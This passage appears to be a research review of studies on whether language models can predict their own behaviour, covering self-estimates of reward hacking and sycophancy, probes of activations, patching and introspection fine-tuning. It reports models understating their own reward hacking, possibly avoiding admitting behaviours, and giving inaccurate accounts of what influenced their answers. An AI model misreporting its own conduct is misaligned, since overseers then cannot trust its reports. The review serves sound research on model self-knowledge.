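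Blandfort recommends asking models about AI agents in general rather than about themselves, since this removes much of the bias. That is good advice for a developer worried about models understating harm, but it does not make individual estimates more accurate. When models predicted from a description, the average absolute error was 27 points for AI agents in general and 25 points for "you". On reward hacking, models' estimates for themselves were 2 points too low on average, while those for AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

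One possible explanation is that models can predict their behaviour but avoid admitting to it. Blandfort tested this with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in, so it never admits to any particular one. Comparing its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour shows how often it includes that behaviour. On four evaluations, these rates had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Slang that treated the behaviour as normal led one model, Llama 4 Maverick, to make informative admissions on PropensityBench, but the same wording didn't work on the other models.

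Some of the difference comes from the wording of the question. "Would you" seems to call for a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI agents in general calls for an estimate of frequency. In a test of different phrasings, 72% of the individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents. When a model answers zero everywhere, its answers may reflect what it treats as right, regardless of how well it can predict its own behaviour.

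### Larger models and written reasoning

The three larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that could be compared, the correlation between predictions from a description and actual behaviour was 0.02 higher for the larger models than for the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval includes a useful improvement, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of scale. With exact items, the average correlations were 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones.

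The study allowed written reasoning in some cases. Questions based on a description required a single number as the answer, but seven of the twelve entries ran with low-effort hidden reasoning. For questions with exact items, the quoted answers include a few sentences of visible reasoning before the prediction. Only the five entries without hidden reasoning were fully tested without chain-of-thought, and only on the questions based on a description. Averaging Blandfort's figures gives a correlation of −0.01 for those five entries and 0.08 for the seven that could reason.

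Comparing the larger models with and without reasoning shows what it changed:

| Change in correlation with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You", description | −0.16 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| "You", exact items | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| AI agents in general, exact items | −0.05 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

Given the exact items, two of the three models predicted themselves better with reasoning, but their predictions about AI agents in general improved more. This suggests that reasoning helped them analyse the items rather than draw on knowledge of themselves. Reasoning can also affect whether a model answers. Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its record on PropensityBench with reasoning off, but answered it with reasoning on.

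The weak results can't be due to a ban on written reasoning. Such reasoning should make the task easier, so the results may overstate what the models could do without it.

### Why both results can hold

A model can predict its individual responses well and still be wrong about how often it behaves a certain way. Suppose it answers ten questions on history and ten on law, and gives in to pushback on three of the history questions and four of the law questions. It correctly predicts all three in history but only one of the four in law, and makes no other mistakes. It is then right on 17 of 20 questions, compared with the 13 it would get by always predicting that it will stand firm. But it predicts that it will give in more often on history (30%) than on law (10%), when it actually gives in more often on law (40%, compared with 30% on history).

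The four models that Blandfort later fine-tuned on single responses show a similar gap between predicting single responses and predicting rates. Before that training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B were already well above the most-common-answer baseline on single responses, but the rates they predicted from a description hardly correlated with their behaviour (0.02 and 0.03). Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, which were close to the baseline or below it, did slightly better with rates. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but DeepSeek and Gemma show that a model without this training can do well at one task and fail at the other.

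The difference plausibly comes from what the model reads. When the question quotes a prompt and asks for the first word of the response, the model can begin its usual answer. A description of "situations like this" contains no prompt to respond to, so the model would have to imagine a representative set of prompts, work out its behaviour on each, and average the results before writing a number.

But this doesn't explain why predictions were still weak when the model saw the exact items. In that case, it predicted each item separately and the researchers did the averaging, so the remaining difficulty must lie in the individual predictions. To predict whether it will give in to pushback, a model has to work out its first answer and then its reaction to a user who disagrees. It also has to express the result as a probability, which it wouldn't normally compute to respond. In the airline evaluations,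 it would have to foresee a whole conversation. Predicting an opening word is much closer to what the network already computes to respond.

Lindsey describes an earlier test in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. This test also involved a single situation, but the models had to predict more than an opening word. They did only slightly better than chance.

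Zeng and colleagues studied cases between these extremes, including how often a feature would appear in repeated responses to one prompt, and whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. They tested 18 models with no special training in predicting themselves. On their measure of skill, where 0 is no better than the dummy predictor, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average, at 0.147. The sample answers contain written reasoning, so this study didn't test prediction without chain-of-thought either. Turning on thinking mode raised skill in some model families and lowered it in others.

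Models can fail to answer even simple questions about how they would respond to a single prompt. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would not change their answer. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

Another example looks like the generic self-description that Blandfort found. Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a problem about how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take, with an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculation gave. In all five runs, it ignored the instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour. When asked which part of the prompt most influenced its answer, it named that instruction, which would have been true of an assistant that followed it. But removing the instruction didn't change the answer, while removing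 the request for hours changed it every time.

Researchers could add Blandfort's control to Introspect-Bench by asking a model to predict the first word of a capable AI assistant's response instead of its own. Equally accurate predictions on both questions wouldn't show that the model lacks access to itself, because it might answer as itself either way. The outsiders in Binder and colleagues' experiments did this even after training on another model's answers. Blandfort also saw signs of this in the development data for exam answers, where models asked to predict a different, named model gave answers that fit their own results better than that model's (0.28 against 0.21). The control would therefore be informative only if researchers also checked whose first word the answers matched.

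## What happens inside the model during self-prediction

Checking whose first word a prediction matches can show that a model is predicting its own response, but not how its network produces the prediction. Suppose a model would respond "Fuji" to a prompt, and correctly predicts that the second character would be "u". Its activations might contain information about "Fuji" before it writes anything. The network might use that information to work out the "u". And the activations that produce the "u" might be the same ones that make the model write "Fuji" when it gets the original prompt. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Researchers have plenty of evidence that activations contain information about a coming response, but much less about which information a model uses to predict that response.

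### Reading a response before the model writes it

Researchers look for information about an upcoming response by recording a model's activations at the end of the prompt and training a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict a property of the response. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) did this with eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted six properties better than chance, including the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution, and which animal the model would introduce into a story. Information about length and steps was clearest in the middle layers. Information about the animal peaked in later layers, so a model predicting its own output would have few layers left to spell the animal's name.

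Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. A probe on layer 18 of 32 predicted the model's choice before it had written a word, and was right 88% of the time on school science questions. The researchers then used the probes' predictions in place of the model's answers whenever the probes' confidence was high enough. Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Probes could also often predict whether the model would refuse a malicious request. They were less accurate when the responses were longer. Despite the paper's title, the predictions came from the probes, and the researchers didn't ask the model about itself.

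A probe may also predict the model's choice using only information that a careful reader could get from the prompt. If option B is obviously correct and the model picks B, a probe that detects correct options will predict the choice without detecting a plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the probe may have learned to reconstruct the property it is meant to detect from other information in the activations.

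In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing a probe of the model's internal activations with predictors given only the text. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories. Another language model marked the main events and labelled whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. At the end of each event, the probe predicted the types of the events to come. In all four models, it beat the base rates for at least four events ahead. But it beat the text-only predictors, which used a numerical summary of the story so far, only on the next event. Much of the apparent foresight could therefore come from what the story already says.

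How far ahead a probe can predict depends on the task. *ParaScopes* (2025) estimates that the activations of Llama 3.2 3B at a paragraph break contain about as much information about the next paragraph as its first 5 to 10 tokens do. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequencies. But in rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line predicted the rhyme word far better, although it was also about eight tokens away. In the path-finding puzzles of *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), activations at the prompt contained more information about the second stop on the route than about the first. Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction gets much worse after the first word, which fits the short horizon on ordinary text.

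### Information the network doesn't use

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its response. Researchers check for this with activation patching, in which they replace activations during one run with those from another and see whether the output changes.

Ma and Rui gave models a first line ending in a word such as "fright" and replaced the activations at the line break with those from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, 63% of the second lines ended in the new rhyme when the researchers did this at the most effective layer. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did, even though probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in those models too. Replacing the activations at "fright" itself did change the rhyme in these two models, so they seem to retrieve it from that word when they generate the end of the second line.

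*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Qwen3 14B meets this standard over short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it writes "an" partly because a representation of "accountant" is already active, and suppressing that representation makes "an" less likely. In couplets, the researchers could often push the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't fit it any better.

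They also repeated Dong and colleagues' animal experiment, and for some models their probes again predicted the animal fairly well. Then they replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and mostly kept its original one. The patch didn't change the activations at earlier prompt tokens, so a plan may still have been encoded there. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't pick the animal until it reaches that point in its output.

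A model could correctly predict its response from information it doesn't use to produce that response. If the activations at the end of the prompt correlate with the animal, a network could learn to name the animal from them and often be right. But the prediction and the response would then have different causes, so one could change without the other.

### Why a model may not be able to report what a probe reads

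Researchers train a probe on hundreds of labelled examples to find information in the model's activations. The model's own layers have not had this training, and to report the information they must carry it to the place where the model writes its answer and turn it into the right words. A probe can also read information in the last layers, where the network has almost no computation left to do this.

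Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their responses in tokens and compared these estimates with the probes' predictions. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. Most fine-tuned models' estimates were only slightly better, and far worse than the probes' predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on token counts and a model has little need to track how many tokens it writes.

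The same gap appears for other properties. *Structured but Silent* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify which capabilities a query required, using three labels. For 29.6% of queries, a probe got all three labels right and the model did not, while the reverse happened for 3.6%.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked the gap between what a probe can detect and what a model can report over the course of training. They altered the activations at one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. A probe scored 37.2% even on the untrained network, whose parameters were random. That network can't report anything, so a probe's success doesn't show that a model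 can report what the probe detects.

A model that answers wrongly may still have access to the relevant information. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight models whether someone had interfered with their computation, and their answers were no better than guesses. But Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in its answers distinguished real interference from a sham, with a score of 0.647 where guessing would give 0.5. Both studies concern artificial changes to activations, so they bear on self-prediction only by analogy.

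### Teaching a model random first words

Naphade and colleagues tested whether a model's self-predictions use what it has learned about responding. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions from the Dolly collection to produce random labels from a set of 50 as the first or second word of its response. Then they asked it questions about those words, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model learned to answer these questions even though none of them had appeared in the training.

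Nobody could guess a random label from general knowledge, so the training must have changed the model's self-predictions as well as its responses. The same thing happened when Binder and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on Claude's responses. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models can pick up introspective abilities from ordinary training.

A simpler possibility is that the model ignored the request for a prediction and responded to the Dolly question as usual. Training had tied each Dolly question to a label, so this response would begin with the right word. The researchers also restricted the model's output to the 50 labels, so even a slight preference for the right label could produce a correct answer.

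Asking for the second word is a better test only if the model has to choose between two labels. Researchers could teach it a different label for each position and check that it gives the right one. They could also ask for the last letter of the label, which would block the shortcut, or for the first word of another assistant's response. If the model gave its own label for the other assistant too, the label would just be its response to anything involving that question.

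### Attention at layer 60

In their other analysis, Naphade and colleagues studied the ethical dilemmas, where a model predicts the verdict it would reach after reasoning in writing. GPT-5.2 gave the clearest behavioural result, but outsiders can't inspect its activations, so the researchers used Qwen3-32B instead. They compared a run where the model gave an immediate verdict with one where it predicted its later verdict.

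The researchers applied the network's final scoring step to the last token's activations at each layer to see which option the network favoured. In their example, the self-prediction run and the immediate run diverged at layer 60 of 64. They then looked at attention, a set of weights adding up to 1 that determine how much information the network takes from each token. The last token's attention was more spread out in the self-prediction run, where its weight on itself was 0.008, compared with 0.059 in the immediate run. Putting the self-prediction run's attention pattern into the immediate run reproduced 23.9% of the shift in the scores for the two options.

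They call this attention diffusion and measure it by entropy:

H = −Σ_i a_i · ln a_i

Here a_i is the weight on token i. Attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n, so more spread means higher entropy. The paper's text says the self-prediction run should have "meaningfully lower" entropy, but a figure caption says its attention is more spread out, so "lower" is probably a slip. The average difference was 0.53. If the unit is nats, that is like spreading attention evenly over 1.7 times as many tokens.

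The difference was very consistent across dilemmas (p < 10⁻¹²), but this shows only that the two prompts have different effects. The self-prediction prompt is about 40 words longer, so attention can spread over more tokens. For a 200-word dilemma, the extra length would raise the entropy of even attention by only about 0.15, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The instructions also differ. The self-prediction prompt tells the model not to solve the dilemma yet, to imagine a future version of itself and to focus on its own biases, while the other prompt asks for probabilities. Any of these instructions could change the attention pattern.

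Naphade and colleagues conjecture that diffusion, the spreading of attention, leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model may get closer to its later verdict by analysing the dilemma better, without modelling itself. This could be tested with a prompt of the same length that asks how another model would decide after reasoning. If attention spread just as much, diffusion would not be specific to self-prediction. The paper's own account leaves about three quarters of the shift unexplained.

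### A shared cause for choices and reports

The best evidence that a report and a behaviour can have the same internal cause comes from Atkinson and colleagues, whose models learned to choose for fictitious characters with hidden preferences. Each character had a random weight p_i for each of five features, and the value of an option x was

U(x) = Σ_i p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

The fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B already chose well, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.83. The researchers compared these two versions of the model to find out what had changed inside the network.

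Fine-tuning had added a small set of weights to every layer. By removing these weights layer by layer, the researchers found that the preferences were five or six layers earlier in the later version of the model. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a network's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if the preference appears in an early enough layer. An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-14B supports this. The model reported its preferences badly when they trained all 40 layers, much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, and badly again when they trained only later ones. The two-hop hypothesis about "Fuji" similarly requires the word to form while there are still layers left to spell it.

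Each of the 32 pairs of models had an inaccurate reporter built on the early version and an accurate one built on the late version. Choosing and reporting relied on more similar parts of the network in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones (0.34 against 0.08). Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

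A causal check switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour came back. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

All the accurate models were built on the late version, so the greater similarity might come from that version's longer training. Within the early version alone, reports were more accurate for characters with more similar patterns, but the correlation was weak (0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38). In Gemma 4 31B, preferences again appeared in earlier layers in an accurate reporter than in an inaccurate one, but accurate reporting didn't come later than good choices.

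The models gave these reports without written reasoning. The researchers supplied an empty reasoning section and the opening of the answer, and the model filled in five feature names and numbers. The later numbers could draw on the earlier ones, but the model could not work through a choice in writing. When the researchers allowed reasoning, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, including early on, when immediate reports failed. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the model could work out its preferences in writing earlier in training than it could state them directly.

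To test self-prediction in the same way, researchers could change "Fuji" to "Everest" in the middle layers while the model reads the quoted sentence. If the prediction changed from "u" to "v", and the same change made the model respond "Everest" to the original prompt, the prediction and the response would share a cause. None of these studies ran this test. Even a positive result would not meet Singh and colleagues' requirement that the model represent the word as its own response. They also argue that a model has a built-in advantage in explaining its own activations, because another model would first have to translate them into its own format.

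### What a single forward pass can contain

The preference experiment also bears on a conjecture in *Strangers to Themselves*. To explain their fine-tuning results, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the forward pass behind a response represents that response's properties, but that no single pass represents how often a model behaves a certain way across many situations.

The probe results support the claim about single responses, at least for their openings and for broad features such as length. But a long response takes hundreds of forward passes, and the animal experiment suggests that the model determines some of its content only while generating it.

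The part about rates seems too general. When one of Pres and colleagues' models has learned to simulate a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, the 0.7 appears directly in its next-token probabilities. Atkinson and colleagues' model can report weights that govern its choices across many pairs of washing machines, although it wasn't trained to report them. In both cases a few learned quantities determine the behaviour in every situation. Giving in to pushback is probably different, because it may depend on the model's confidence in each answer and on how the user objects. A narrower conjecture is that models can learn to report a rate if a few quantities set it and the network computes them early enough, but not if the rate only results from many unrelated computations.

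Researchers could test this by training one model to give in to pushback at a fixed rate per subject, and another to give in on individually chosen questions that add up to the same rates. Neither would get any training in reporting its rates. If only the first could state its rates, the narrower conjecture would be right. If neither could, Blandfort and Pawar's version would look stronger.

For existing models, researchers could train a probe to predict from a model's activations how often it shows a given behaviour. The probe would have to work on behaviours it was not trained on. It would also have to beat a predictor that sees only the text, because a description of a situation is already good evidence of how assistants behave in it. Researchers could then shift the activations along the probe's direction. If the model's actual rate and its stated rate moved together, the network would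 contain a representation of the rate that both depend on.
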